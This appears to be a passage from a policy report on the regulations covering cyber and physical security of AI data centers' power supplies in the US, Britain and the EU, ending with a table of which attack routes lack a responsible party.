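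There are also practical objections to a separate sector for data centers. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and a new sector would add to its work. The sector would overlap with the information technology sector, which could leave companies answering to two agencies. New standards might slow construction and would be easiest for the largest companies to afford. Designation might also strengthen a data center's claim to get its power back before its neighbors, which would be unpopular after a blackout and hard to justify for a training run.

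Election systems, which the federal government designated as critical infrastructure in January 2017, are a useful precedent. Several states objected to what they saw as federal interference. The designation brought more information sharing and voluntary help, but no federal security standards. AI companies could get some of the same help without a designation, since the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing center.

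Designating data centers as critical infrastructure would be worthwhile if it came with the legal power to set standards and enough staff to use it. Designation alone would mostly give data centers a government point of contact. A narrower law could do more by requiring large sites in any sector to report attacks and meet a recovery target.

Government contracts already impose some requirements on data-center power. Cloud services that host federal systems must meet the requirements of FedRAMP, the government's cloud security program. For all but the least sensitive systems, these include the power controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalog. But FedRAMP covers only the cloud service the government buys, so a lab could run its federal work in a compliant data center and train its next model at a site FedRAMP doesn't cover.

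### Rules on foreign equipment

In May 2020 US President Trump declared an emergency and restricted purchases of grid equipment from foreign adversaries. That December the Department of Energy barred utilities that supplied important military sites from buying certain Chinese equipment. The Biden administration suspended Trump's order in January 2021, and the department withdrew its ban in April.

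The AI Action Plan revived the idea and tied it to data centers, calling for the energy and telecommunications infrastructure that supports AI to be free of foreign adversaries' technology, including software. The plan was not binding. The August 2026 order made part of it law more than a year later.

Unlike NERC CIP, the August order applies to equipment inside the data center's fence. Depending on the detailed rules, which are due later in December, a data center could be legally required to remove a Chinese battery but not to change the factory password on a French UPS.

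Other restrictions apply to particular products or buyers. The Federal Communications Commission's July 2026 action on new foreign inverters, since narrowed, affects what manufacturers can sell. Starting in October 2027, the Defense Department cannot buy batteries from six Chinese companies, including CATL and BYD. A 2025 tax law denies clean energy credits to new solar and battery projects that rely too heavily on Chinese suppliers. Data centers can still buy Chinese batteries, but they may cost more after tax.

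Texas, which hosts the Abilene campus, has had a state law since 2021 that bars companies there from signing contracts that give businesses under Chinese, Iranian, North Korean or Russian control access to critical infrastructure, including the power grid. The law exempts access that the owner allows for warranty and product support, which is how manufacturers usually reach their machines.

These measures mostly sort equipment by country, which is easy to check at a port but misses flaws in products from friendly countries. CIP-013 requires utilities to manage the risk from every vendor but lets them choose a vendor from a hostile country. A data center on the customer's side of the meter has to follow only the country-based rules.

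### Britain and the European Union

Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gave operators closer contact with government and the NCSC, and help in an emergency, but no new legal duties. Britain still needed a law to add requirements after taking the step that American advocates want.

The UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would regulate data centers of 1 MW or more, or 10 MW or more if a company uses the site only for its own work. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee them. Operators would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours, provide details within 72 hours, and tell customers who are likely to be affected. Fines could reach £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Members of Parliament debated the bill's principles in January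 2026, and many of its details depend on later regulations.

British electricity companies above a certain size have had cybersecurity duties since 2018. The threshold for a power generator is 2 GW, so the small plant that hackers shut down in July 2026 was probably below it. The rules generally cover networks whose failure could affect more than 250,000 customers.

The European Union goes further than either country on a data center's own power supply. Its NIS2 directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024, covers companies that provide data center services, including the equipment for power distribution and cooling. These companies must manage risks from their suppliers and give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The most important companies face fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of turnover.

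A 2024 implementing regulation under NIS2 requires data center companies to protect their facilities from power failures, consider redundant supplies, and test and maintain the equipment. Where appropriate, they must also arrange emergency deliveries, such as fuel for generators. If an outage like Google's in London happened in the EU, it would raise the question of whether the operator had tested its generators properly. NIS2 doesn't apply to a data center that a company runs only for itself, so a lab that built its own might be exempt from the data center rules, though it could still have duties as a cloud provider.

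The EU's companion law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, deals with physical threats such as sabotage. Governments had until July 2026 to name the organizations it covers, and those organizations must then assess their risks and protect their sites. The main duties apply to electricity companies but not to data centers, because NIS2 already covers the physical environment of data centers' computers. Germany's version, which the Bundestag passed in January 2026, generally covers only facilities that serve at least 500,000 people. The arson attack in Berlin that month cut off power to about 45,000 households, so a very damaging attack can hit equipment below that threshold.

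European rules on Chinese suppliers are less developed. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would let the EU identify high-risk suppliers and restrict their products in critical sectors, including energy. Lithuania has already banned remote access from China to solar, wind and battery sites above 100 kilowatts. Removing the remote connection is much cheaper than replacing the equipment, which can stay in place.

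### Who has to defend what

The table shows the position in the United States in December 2026.

| Route of attack | Who has a legal duty | What the duty leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sabotage | Transmission owners, at substations vital to grid stability | Substations that matter only to their customers; equipment inside the campus |
| Intrusion into control systems | Companies registered with NERC | Campus controls, exempt on-site plants and much of local distribution |
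| Compromised firmware | Companies registered with NERC, when buying high- and medium-impact systems; buyers of equipment under the August order | Accidental flaws in a data center's own power equipment |
| Hostile workloads | Nobody | Everything, until ride-through rules limit some of the effects |
| Withheld spare parts | Nobody, beyond a duty to study the loss of some grid equipment | Buying or sharing spares |

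Hostile workloads and a lack of spare parts are the two attack routes with no responsible party. A hostile workload starts on a cloud company's computers and disturbs a developer's electrical equipment and perhaps a utility's grid, so each company can reasonably regard it as someone else's problem. Spare parts have an obvious owner, but no regulator can order a company to hold a transformer that factories can't deliver for two and a half years. The Defense Production Act measure of April 2026 could help pay for more factories, but it doesn't require anyone to keep a spare.

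The table's entry for physical sabotage is the most misleading, because a utility with a good CIP-014 program may have guards and strong walls at a substation that keeps three states stable but only a fence at the one that supplies a $40 billion campus. Regulators have a fair reason for this, since other customers would otherwise pay to protect one company's investment. The fairest solution is probably to make the campus's owner pay for the extra protection as a condition of connecting to the grid, much as xAI paid for its own substation in Memphis.

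Contracts can fill most of the other gaps, because the lab, the cloud company and the developer already have agreements with one another. Notification is the easiest place to start, since American utilities must already report a successful attack to the government within an hour, and notifying their largest customers too would take almost no extra work.
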